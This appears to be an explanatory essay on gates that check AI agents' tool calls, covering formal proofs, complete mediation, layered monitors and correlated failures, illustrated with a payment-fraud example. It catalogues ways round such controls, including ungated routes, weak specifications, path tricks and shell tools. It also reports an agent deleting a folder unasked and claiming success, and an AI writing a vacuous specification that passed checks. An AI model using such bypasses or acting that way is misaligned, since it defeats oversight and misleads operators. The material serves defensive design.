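# Action gates that can be bypassed: what their cost, delay and warning are worth

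## Action gates and the ways round them

An action gate is a check outside an AI model that allows or blocks the model's proposed actions before they take effect. Engineers fit gates to AI agents, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems with persistent objectives that perceive their environment, plan over several steps and act on other systems through tools. A malicious email that would make a chatbot write a misleading paragraph can make an agent run code, hand over private files or take some other step that cannot be undone.

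An agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are short structured requests, such as "transfer 4,000 euros to this account", that ordinary software carries out. Many agents run a call as soon as the model produces it, according to *Think Before You Act* (2026). A gate checks the call before it runs. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), for example, the gate for airline bookings is a small program that checks calls that would change a reservation. It looks up the reservation and tests the call against the airline's written policy, for instance whether the ticket qualifies for cancellation. If the call fails, the program rejects it and returns the reason to the agent. Some gates can also replace the proposed action with a safer one.

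The strongest gates require a formal proof, a mathematical argument written so that a computer can check every step. But almost every real gate has a *bypass*, a way of reaching the same outcome without satisfying the check. People disagree about whether a gate with a known or suspected bypass (a *bypassable gate*) is worth having.

### Why gate the action and not the model

Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will behave well in general. Testers can find bad behaviour, but they can't rule it out on inputs they haven't tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. Its developer evaluated it for several months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

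A gate avoids this difficulty because it checks the proposed action, which requires no insight into the model. A theorem in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) assumes that the checker is ordinary software rather than another AI model, that its code is correct, and that every privileged action passes through it. Under these assumptions, no model output can cause an action that the checker denies, though the model may still suggest terrible things in text.

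The main reason not to gate every action is that gates can make agents less useful. If a person must approve each step, delegation loses much of its point, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Automatic gates can also reduce how much an agent gets done. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran a small agent through 949 test episodes with and without a gate in which a second, smaller language model judged each call. With the gate, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate also stopped 78% of all the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

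*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a narrower gate, which performed better. The gate's one fixed rule blocked any call that writes data until a required verification step had run. None of 467 write calls ran too early, against 4.3% for the same agent without the gate. Task success was 49.0% with the gate and 46.2% without it, a difference within the noise. The comparison between the two experiments is only suggestive, because the gates differed in breadth and also because one relied on a fallible model and the other on a hard rule.

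The usual reasoning is to put the most burdensome check where a mistake would be large and irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, that was told to archive a single file and then permanently delete everything in a documents folder. The agent did so without asking for confirmation and reported success. A gate on mass deletion would have added almost no burden on ordinary days.

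High-stakes rules can also be easier to write down if they are narrow. An engineer can hope to state a rule like "This DNA synthesiser must not make these pathogens" exactly, and Dalrymple and colleagues list it among the tractable near-term projects. The rule "This chatbot must never give harmful advice" can't be stated that precisely, because whether advice does harm depends on too many facts about the person who receives it.

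### What a proof about a gate covers

Research on proof-backed safeguards is called *guaranteed safe AI*, a term from the same paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. In their framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then certifies, ideally with a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For an agent that makes payments, the world model would cover accounts, fees and what the transfer tool does. The specification might limit the money leaving the firm to 5,000 euros a day, and the verifier would establish that a proposed transfer respects that limit.

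The British research funder ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, built a programme on this idea. Its thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that checks proof certificates produced by a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). The untrusted AI would do the hard work of finding a proof, and the trusted gatekeeper would only have to check it. Frontier models would also help to build the mathematical description of the world, which humans would audit, and to train a controller simple enough to verify.

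The programme has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first field of application. The main reason for the change, according to an interview published by ARIA (2025), was that many of the AI capabilities the programme had meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway. So the gatekeeper remains a proposal for deploying AI in general, while researchers build working gates for particular tools.

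Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi have worked out one such gate in detail. Their agent runs inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment that holds the money and the credentials. Every tool call must come with a proof. The Airlock itself determines what the proof must establish, and the call runs only if a small program verifies the proof. In their example, a travel agent has a budget of 2,000 euros, including fees. It may make payments of any amount in any order if it proves each time that the next payment keeps the total within budget. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi prove that such limits hold at every instant for every agent, including a malicious one.

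Strictly, the result holds only for the Airlock's records. To extend it to the world, Ciliberto and colleagues need three further conditions. The records must continue to describe the world correctly, since a payment entered within budget does not establish that the hotel charged no extra fee. Keeping the limits must give the protection people wanted. And the agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock. Mathematics can settle part of this once someone has written down what "safe" means, but judging whether the model matches the world takes inspection, testing and trust.

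Dalrymple and colleagues quantify that dependence. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that relies on it justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the rule holds over n steps. If ε is one in a thousand and each step is a day, the guaranteed minimum confidence over a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%, even though the proof contains no errors.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

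Some rules lie beyond any gate that must decide on the spot, even with a perfect world model. Ray asked which ones, for a gate that rules on each action just before it irrevocably takes effect. The gate has to meet two demands. It must be *sound*, meaning that it never lets through a sequence of actions that breaks the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it never interferes with a sequence that would have kept it. Ray's theorem is that a gate can meet both demands exactly when the rule has two properties:

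- Every violation shows at a definite step. At some point the record of actions so far already breaks the rule, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Computer scientists call a rule of this type a *safety property*.
- The gate's memory is enough to tell whether the record so far is still good. In Ray's model the memory consists of a fixed number of states and registers plus running counters.

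A daily payment cap has both. Ray's example limits how much an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The gate needs one counter per recipient per day and a reliable clock, and it never has to predict future events. Suppose the cap is 5,000 euros and 3,000 have already gone to a recipient. A transfer of 2,500 would bring the total to 5,500, so the gate blocks it and the counter stays at 3,000. The gate would allow a transfer of 2,000.

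A gate that must immediately allow or block each payment cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Once it allows a payment, it cannot call it back if the confirmation never comes. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a customer who would have confirmed. Waiting after the payment doesn't help, because a missing confirmation never proves the rule broken when it could still arrive the next day. Software could enforce the rule by holding the payment in a queue until the confirmation came in, but only because the payment would not yet have happened.

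The general proof is similar. If a rule is not a safety property, some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though every finite beginning of that sequence is also the beginning of a permitted one. A transparent gate must allow each step, so it allows the whole violation. Conversely, a gate can enforce any safety property by keeping a record of actions and refusing any step that would make the record break the rule. Letting the gate replace actions does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules, though it can make refusals less disruptive.

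Ray's use of "certified" rests on a theorem that assumes the facts the gate consults, such as the size of a transfer, are correct. Whether an email contains personal data is a judgement, and if a fallible model makes it, the guarantee is only a bound on the error rate under statistical assumptions. The theorem also does not cover how a block changes what the agent proposes next, which Ray treats separately.

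### Three kinds of bypass

All of this concerns actions that reach the gate and rules as written. Bypasses fall outside those limits, and there are three kinds.

The most common way round a gate is an *ungated route*, a path to the same outcome that never passes the gate. A payment tool may have a cap, for example, but an employee can still log in to the bank's website and send the money by hand. Routes inside software are harder to see. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists retries, alternative credentials, background processes and direct calls to the underlying service. It recommends trying to reach the protected service with the agent's own credentials, then switching the gate off and checking whether anything still gets through. Designers do miss routes. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate built into an operating system's core, first claimed that all 123 paths through the system went through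 the check. It later withdrew the claim and disclosed six ungated paths, all among the requests that programs make directly to the operating system. Security engineers call the requirement that no such path exist *complete mediation*. Some designs claim it only within their own boundary. The guarantee in *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), for example, covers only actions that pass through its own instrumented components.

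An action can also bypass a gate by passing its check and still doing harm, because the specification or the world model missed something. Ray's cap applies to each recipient separately, so a fraudster with twenty bank accounts can collect twenty times the cap in a day. Each transfer has a valid proof that it satisfies the rule, but the rule is too weak. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes the same distinction between whether a proof rests on no unproven axioms and whether the conditions that humans wrote into it are adequate. The check in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) is even narrower, covering only whether an action as written can run validly and unambiguously, not whether it is the right action. Capable agents make this kind of bypass more likely, since an agent that optimises within the written limits will tend toward harmful actions that those limits were meant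 to prevent but still allow.

The remaining kind of bypass is interference with the gate itself: its software, its credentials or the people who run it. For example, somebody might persuade an administrator to raise the cap to ten million, or steal the key that the tool uses to identify itself to the bank. A proof doesn't protect against this unless it also covers the machinery underneath. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ciliberto and colleagues ask users to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools. A thief with a stolen key also pays by an ungated route, but the theft belongs here because the remedy is to guard the gate's own secrets.

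### A payment agent with a capped tool

This example illustrates the valuation with invented numbers. A firm has an AI agent that pays its suppliers through a payment tool. A gate on the tool caps total payments at 5,000 euros a day across all recipients, so splitting a sum between accounts does not get round the cap. The firm has a proof that the cap holds for every call through the tool.

A fraudster wants one million euros from this firm and has three routes. Before the firm installed the gate, the easiest was to forge invoices and supporting emails that would lead the agent to pay through the tool, which would take about 30 days' work. Persuading an employee to send the money through the bank's website would take 40 days, and stealing the tool's key to the bank would take 90.

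The gate closes the 30-day route in practice. The forged invoices may still fool the agent, but at 5,000 euros a day, taking the million would require 200 daily payments, all unnoticed. The proof doesn't cover the employee, who never uses the tool, so the 40-day route stays open. The remaining question is what the gate is worth while that route exists.

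## The case for a gate that can be bypassed

A fraudster can get around the payment cap by using the bank's website, but the cap's defenders think it is worth having anyway. They argue that it stops mistakes inside the tool, and that it makes a determined person work harder, delays them and makes the workaround look suspicious.

The claim about mistakes is the easiest to defend. Suppose the agent misreads a decimal point and tries to pay 48,000 euros instead of 4,800. It isn't looking for a way around the cap, so when the gate refuses the call, it doesn't turn to the bank's website, and somebody checks the invoice. The gate can also deter casual misuse. An employee who would ask the agent to overpay a friend's company may balk at logging in and sending the money under their own name.

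Even people who doubt the rest of the case can accept that a bypassable gate is useful for preventing accidents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that such mechanisms are often essential, even if a user can deliberately bypass them, but warned against relying on them to stop a systematic attack. The other claims therefore have to hold for people or agents who are trying to get around the gate.

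The cap adds only ten days of work for these fraudsters, however strong the proof is. It closes the 30-day route, and the shortest one left is the 40-day route through the website. A fraudster prepared to spend 35 days on the theft would have succeeded before the cap and now gives up, but one prepared to spend 60 days moves to the website. Real detours may take much less work.

The cap also slows theft through the tool itself. Suppose forged invoices still fool the agent, and the firm's accountant checks the books every Friday evening. The proof guarantees that no more than 25,000 euros can leave through the tool between Monday and Friday, whereas without the cap the whole million could leave on Monday. This delay is useful only because the accountant checks the books.

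Bypassing the gate can also expose the fraudster. The agent has hardly any honest reason to open the bank's website when its payment tool works, so an attempt to do so deserves a closer look than another invoice. The same attempt by an employee is a weaker signal, because employees sometimes pay urgent bills by hand.

### Work factor and compromise recording

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper sets out eight design principles for protecting information in computers, including complete mediation. They also discussed two principles suggested by analysts of physical security, which they thought carried over to computers only imperfectly.

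One is the *work factor*, the work needed to get round a protection compared with the resources of whoever might try. Their example is a password of four letters, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who types a guess every ten seconds needs about 53 days to try them all, while a computer that makes a million guesses a second needs less than half a second. The password may therefore keep out a nosy colleague but not industrial spies.

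The other is *compromise recording*, which means making sure a breach leaves a trace even if nothing stops it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the next person to use it will notice. If the papers contain a military plan, its owners can then replace it, which makes the stolen copy worthless.

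When a strong payment cap has a known detour, the cap's value depends on how hard the detour is to use and whether using it leaves evidence.

Saltzer and Schroeder's doubts apply to the cap too. The password calculation works because a designer can count the trials an attacker needs. But many computer protections can't be defeated by repeated trials. The attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. A proof-backed gate is an extreme case. No amount of trying will get a 6,000-euro payment through a correctly built cap of 5,000, so the work needed to defeat the check directly is infinite. That figure doesn't help the firm, which needs to know how long it takes to find another route, whether that is 40 days or one afternoon.

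They doubted records for a different reason. Breaking into a cabinet leaves physical damage, but breaking into a computer usually doesn't, and a clever intruder can undo the logical damage and alter the record of the break-in.

Most analysts and developers have nevertheless adopted both principles, work factor and compromise recording, according to Smith (2012), who compared the 1975 list with current security practice. The work factor is the reason for longer passwords and larger encryption keys. After decades of experience with other kinds of weakness, engineers can also apply the idea more widely than Saltzer and Schroeder could. Compromise recording became event logging and auditing, which Smith regards as essential to every secure system.

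This is good evidence that engineers find the principles useful, but it doesn't fully answer the original doubts. Smith concedes that the work factors of different attacks often can't be compared. For example, guessing a key and scanning a network for a weak server are both trial-and-error searches, but they take very different amounts of effort. Saltzer's 2009 textbook with Frans Kaashoek also keeps complete mediation but leaves out both of the doubtful principles.

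Smith lists complete mediation among the principles that no longer play a central role in practice. Modern networks spread access decisions across firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, and no single device has enough information to decide alone. Anyone who refuses to install a gate until nothing can bypass it is applying a standard that ordinary computer security has largely abandoned.

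Keeping a record where the intruder can't reach it partly answers the doubt about records. In the payment example, the bank has its own list of payments from the firm's account. If the firm compares that list with the gate's log every day, any payment that appears at the bank but not in the log must have bypassed the gate. Deleting entries from the log wouldn't hide the payment. The fraudster would have to forge a matching entry or alter the bank's records.

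Saltzer and Schroeder also mention that a researcher named Hollingsworth proposed secretly building apparent weaknesses into a system and monitoring who tries to exploit them. They set the idea aside as counterintelligence, but it suggests that a gate bypass the firm knows about and watches may do less harm than one nobody has found yet, and may even help.

### Layers around the gate

A gate that can be bypassed is a weak defence by itself, so engineers combine it with other protections, an arrangement they call *defence in depth*. Smith defines this as building a system with independent layers of security, so that an attacker must defeat several of them to succeed.

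Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Nobody can yet vouch for a learned system's behaviour, so they trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can analyse thoroughly by conventional methods.

They use nuclear power stations as an example. A control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. A limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within a safe range while it runs. If the plant still breaches a safety limit, a shutdown system stops it. The case for the plant's safety depends on the shutdown system, because only it has the necessary guarantee. But the limitation system is useful because it almost certainly reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

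A bypassable gate can do the same job. Suppose the bank holds every transfer above 50,000 euros until one of the firm's directors confirms it by phone. Without the tool's cap, any misread decimal point could trigger a call, and a director who gets several false alarms a day will soon start saying yes without thinking. The cap stops the tool from making large payments, so calls become rare and each one concerns a payment that somebody made by another route.

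In this example, as in the power station, the leaky layer has a stronger one behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby's most credible designs for AI all include a backup guard that uses no machine learning and that engineers have analysed thoroughly. Their argument supports adding a bypassable gate to a hard barrier (a protection that stops an attack outright unless the attacker finds a further flaw) much more than it supports using a bypassable gate with nothing behind it. They add that recovering from failures doesn't directly suit systems whose failures would be irreversible. For those systems, they would use the same techniques to give early warning and detect near misses.

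Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative", but Ammann, who wrote ARIA's revised thesis, defends the proposals in terms quite close to Bloomfield and Rushby's. Ammann tells critics that the approach doesn't promise complete safety or solve every risk from AI, and describes it as a critical part of a portfolio of research. Because the world model may be wrong, Ammann wants a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to more conservative operation if the two diverge.

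Ammann also argues that guarantees over short periods can be enough. In one design, an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts runs the system while a simple baseline controller stands by. The verifier only has to show that the baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next step or two, not that the advanced controller will be safe forever. If it can't show this, the baseline controller takes over immediately. For the payment agent, the verifier might check whether the firm could still pay this month's wages if the agent stopped after its next payment.

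One critic replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. I think this is a good objection to the claim that the proof settles everything, but Ammann doesn't make that claim. The proof's conclusions depend on the model being right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't.

Ammann's reply is still not a defence of bypassable gates. The additional layers are mainly meant to catch errors in the model, and the design sends the AI's outputs through the verifier without leaving a known way round it. The reply supports combining guarantees with other protections, but leaves open what a guarantee is worth once somebody can avoid it.

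### When layers fail together

The main objection to defence in depth is that the layers may all fail at once. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses have a single shared cause, such as a forged supplier record that all three layers consult. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The shared cause lets 2% of harmful actions past all three layers. Each layer independently misses another 8%, and those misses coincide 0.08³ of the time, or about 0.05%. The joint miss rate is therefore about 2.05%, some twenty times the rate for fully independent layers.

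The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change to the three layers with a shared cause | Calculation | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 + 0.08³ | 2.05% |
| Halve the misses that each layer makes independently | 0.02 + 0.04³ | 2.01% |
| Add a fourth layer with the same weakness | 0.02 + 0.08⁴ | 2.00% |
| Halve the shared cause | 0.01 + 0.08³ | 1.05% |
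| Add a fourth layer that misses 10% but lacks the weakness | 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.08³) | 0.21% |

Improving the existing layers at what they already do, or adding another of the same kind, barely reduces the joint miss rate. Adding a mediocre fourth layer that doesn't rely on the forged record cuts it by a factor of ten. The value of a formal gate therefore depends mainly on which weaknesses it shares with the protections around it.

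Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate that two components fail independently, and no strong reason to believe they do, because some situations are difficult for any component. They think engineers can still justify modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent.

Researchers have recently started looking for those signs in AI safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques by the conditions under which each might fail. It notes that layering them would add no protection if they all failed under exactly the same conditions.

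Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, provide the formula for intermediate cases. If two layers miss a share p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two layers that each miss 10%, this gives a joint miss rate of 1% when the correlation ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1. Positive correlation makes a second layer less valuable, but in this example the layer is worthless only if the correlation is perfect.

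Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two open chat models, attacked each safeguard with prompts tailored to it, and checked whether the same harmful requests got past different safeguards. For comparison, they attacked a model with no safeguard twice and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two sets of successes. They could not distinguish the correlation for any pair of safeguards from this baseline. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easy to get answered whatever the safeguard. Request difficulty explained 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the guard model, a separate AI model that classifies prompts and responses.

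This suggests that safeguards that look very different can fail on the same cases even when they share no flaw. But Alotaibi and Ahmed caution that tailoring a separate prompt to each safeguard doesn't show how often a single prompt defeats two of them, or what an attacker could do against all seven together. They also tested requests to chatbots, which may differ from actions by agents.

### Whether a formal gate and a learned monitor share weaknesses

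The closest measurement for agents' actions is in Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Yang tested two kinds of protection on 560 actions that a gate should block. One was a set of 174 fixed rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text. The other was a group of language models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 7 of the 560, or 1.3%, did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation gives 1.1%, but 29 actions, or 5.2%, got past both. Using judges from different companies didn't help much. By Yang's measure, a pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, while the rules plus one judge were worth about two.

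Yang also found that a layer's accuracy when tested alone does not reliably predict how much it adds to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but caught none of the harmful actions that three judges together had missed. The miss rate also depends heavily on whether people are available to review actions. One judge, which often recommended human review, missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those recommendations count as catches, and 9.8% if nobody is there to review them.

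This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine a rule-based gate with a learned monitor, but there are several reasons for caution:

- No attacker adapted to the gates, and somebody who knows both layers can look for actions that slip past both.
- The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection about cloud services and similar systems that the default rules don't target. Failing differently from a judge is of limited use to a layer that fails half the time.
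- On risky commands from another team's collection, pairs of rules and judges came out only about midway between fully shared and independent failure.
- Pattern-matching rules are not proofs, and Yang did not test stricter mechanisms such as gates that check explicit permissions.

Yang concludes that the tests detected no link between the failures of rules and judges, which is weaker than showing that the failures are independent.

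Theory also gives a reason to expect a proof and a learned monitor to work well together. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two protective components, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Engineers can only estimate how often component A fails. Component B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that they can plausibly claim it is perfect, though they might be mistaken. The probability that the system fails is at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B is not perfect (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*).

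If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is flawed, the worst case is that it fails every time A does, so the system fails at most as often as A. Suppose the firm's learned monitor misses 10% of harmful payments, and the firm thinks there is a 5% chance that the cap has a flaw. The probability that a harmful payment gets past both is at most 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, even if the two components fail on the same payments.

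However, those two numbers are the firm's estimates, and as Zhao and colleagues point out, an assessor's beliefs about them won't be independent. For example, the firm might think it equally likely that its analysis of the threats was careful or careless. If it was careful, the monitor misses 5% and the chance of a flaw in the cap is 1%. If it was careless, the figures are 15% and 9%. The averages are still 10% and 5%, but the bound is now the average of 0.05% and 1.35%, which is 0.7%.

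A proof also doesn't rule out shared weaknesses. A monitor that looks at one payment at a time will probably miss the twenty-account fraud that defeats Ray's per-recipient cap, because every payment looks ordinary. Safeguards can also fail together when they rely on the same information. Bloomfield and Rushby don't regard a guard as assurable if it gets its picture of the surroundings from the AI system it is guarding, since one error would mislead both. They contrast this with a drone that must stay inside a fixed area, where a conventional navigation system can tell the guard where the drone is. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, similarly found that monitors which read the same source fail together, and that adding a rule engine restored the conditions for an approval rule that was both safe and workable against the attacks in the experiment. The firm's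 cap on total payments is less exposed to this problem because it needs only the amounts and a clock. A gate that checks payees against a list of approved suppliers could fail along with the monitor if both trust the same list.

The calculation with the possibly perfect gate also assumes that the harmful payment must pass the gate. On the route through the bank's website, the probability that the gate is "not perfect" is 1, so the bound is just the monitor's miss rate. If the monitor watches only the payment tool, a firm could have three excellent, independent layers on that tool and still have no protection on the 40-day route. The firm would gain more by having the monitor also watch website payments, which the proof doesn't cover, than by adding a second monitor to the tool.

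## The case that only an unavoidable gate counts

A stricter view is that the firm shouldn't count the cap as protection against fraud at all while the website stays open. The proof covers only payments that go through the tool. A fraudster who knows this will use the website instead, so the proof doesn't affect whether the firm loses its million. On this view, a gate is worth its cost only when nobody can get the money out without passing it.

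The argument is strongest when the harm is irreversible and somebody is trying to cause it. One successful theft does the harm, even if the firm had shut the other routes. More than fifty years ago, computer security researchers worked out what an unavoidable gate requires.

### The reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Three years before their paper, a panel working for the US Air Force had set out the requirements for a mechanism that does this checking. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The panel worried about a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's secrets.

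The panel's answer, which Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes, was the *reference monitor*. It checks every attempt by any program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does this has to meet three requirements:

- **It must be tamper-proof.** If somebody can alter the check, its results are worthless.
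- **The system must always invoke it.** If designers exempt some programs, those programs become part of the security machinery, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.
- **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case, or that the system always invokes it.

The second requirement is complete mediation, and the payment example illustrates Anderson's reason for it. If the firm exempts the website from the cap, the website, the bank's login system and every employee with a password become part of the firm's security machinery. The firm would have to show that nobody can tamper with any of them, and it could not show that for the employees.

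Anderson's example of a failure is a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system was not a reliable check itself, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and test teams had already broken into it.

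The computers of the time gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attack, according to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972). Restricting users to a few fixed commands made an attack harder, but a malicious user could still probe for flaws with nonsense inputs or unexpected interruptions.

Even a perfect reference monitor depends on things outside it. Anderson lists correct identification of users, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware. A gate is therefore only ever unavoidable within some boundary, and somebody has to defend that boundary by other means.

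### The cheapest route

A fraudster who knows every route and wants to do as little work as possible will take the cheapest. If the routes take c₁, c₂, … cₙ days, the work needed for the theft is

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

In the payment example, the forged invoices take 30 days, the website 40 and the stolen key 90, so C is 30 without a gate and 40 with the proven cap. If the bank also agrees to refuse all payments ordered through the website, C becomes 90.

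The ten days that the cap adds don't depend on how good it is, as long as it takes at least 40 days to defeat. The table compares four versions of the check, with invented figures for the two unproven ones:

| Check on the payment tool | Days to defeat the check | Cheapest route with the website open | Cheapest route with the website closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Weak | 35 | 35 | 35 |
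| Very good | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Proven | Impossible | 40 | 90 |

Replacing the very good check with a proven one adds nothing while the website is open, but adds 30 days once it is closed.

Closing the website is also useless by itself, because the fraudster would forge invoices instead. The two measures together add 60 days, but how much each contributes depends on which the firm adopts first. If it installs the proven cap first, the cap adds ten days and closing the website adds 50. If it closes the website first, that adds nothing and the cap adds 60.

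If a firm already has the very good check and can afford only one more project, proving the check correct would leave C at 40, while getting the bank to refuse website payments would raise it to 60. Only after that would a proof be worth paying for. Against this kind of fraudster, money helps only if the firm spends it on making the cheapest open route more expensive, and only until that route costs as much as the next one.

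The calculation is also optimistic because the firm can include only the routes it knows about. If an unknown route takes 12 days, C is 12 whatever the firm does to the other three.

Anderson's panel estimated the cost of breaking into the computers of 1972. Someone familiar with a system would need a month or less and under $3,000. If engineers repaired every known flaw, the attacker would have to find a new one, which would take up to three months and raise the total cost to about $8,000.

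After a test team broke into one large system, engineers made more than 250 changes, and the repairs and testing took 10 to 15 years of labour. At the $2,000 a month the panel allowed for an analyst, that comes to between $240,000 and $360,000 to add about $5,000 to the attacker's costs. The panel's figures are estimates based on experience with such exercises, and they come from one generation of machines. They still illustrate how a defender can spend a lot on known routes and leave a cheap one open.

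### A verified agent framework

The same limit applies to current work on AI agents. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker for proofs about programs, to verify PocketFlow, a minimal framework for agents built on language models. A framework is the software that carries out the actions a model chooses.

The proof represents the model as a procedure that can return any action from a fixed menu of four types, and shows that the framework obeys its rules whatever the procedure returns. A cleverer or more malicious model can only choose from the same menu, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve.

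Moon and Varshney first prove that every step of a simplified machine obeys the rules for every possible sequence of actions. They then prove that, given the same action, every step of a more detailed model of the framework matches some step of the simplified machine, and that the match preserves the rules. The two start in matching states and each step keeps them matched, so the detailed model obeys the rules indefinitely. Dafny checks the proof and translates the verified code into Python.

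The verified framework follows three rules:

- The agent may read files only inside a designated folder.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may take no more than a set number of steps.

When Moon and Varshney fed the resulting Python program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones.

This is a strong result about everything that passes through the menu. To extend it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney need a condition they call *effect exclusivity*, which means the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified framework. This is complete mediation again, and they assume it in their proof. The theorem does not cover direct calls to Python, file or network access that the surrounding system allows, or flaws in the operating system or hardware.

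Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. But sandboxes can be bypassed too, and Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that gave attackers extra privileges and existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026.

An agent can also bypass the gate by using an approved tool. If the approved list includes a shell, which runs any command it receives, every call to the shell satisfies the rule about approved tools, and the agent can do anything the shell can do. Moon and Varshney accept that a general-purpose tool like this reduces the guarantee to whatever the tool itself guarantees. The strength of the result therefore depends on how narrow the approved list is.

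The wording of a rule can also leave a gap. The published theorem states the first rule as a condition on how a file's path begins. A request for "/work/../payroll" begins with "/work" but leads to a different folder. Unless other code first works out where the path leads, the request would satisfy the rule, and the proof would still be correct.

One of Moon and Varshney's own tests produced a worse gap. They had AI models write the specifications and proofs, and added three checks to catch specifications too weak to be useful. One test agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list. The standard specification template had a place for tool calls but none for documents. When the AI model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the record of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was then true because there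 were none. The specification passed all three checks and Dafny accepted the proof, but the proof placed no limit on which documents the agent read.

Moon and Varshney list three ways a deployed system could fail: the proof fails, some effect bypasses the modelled menu, or the rules don't capture what people wanted. Dafny can detect only the first.

The same limit applies to work on payments. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies when a high-risk action may receive the authority to run, and reports tests of a small implementation on financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded. This would stop an agent from using one approval twice. But Wu and colleagues say their specification doesn't establish that every high-risk action goes through the check, or that there is no other route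 to the same authority. Both depend on how the system is deployed.

New routes can also appear after the firm has checked for them. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that runs agents and checks permissions but offers no formal guarantees. It lists plugins and sub-agents (agents that the first one calls on for help) among the threats, because they can give an agent more ways to act than its user expected.

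### Whether the proof describes the real system

Critics of guaranteed safe AI similarly distinguish between what a proof shows and what happens in the world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

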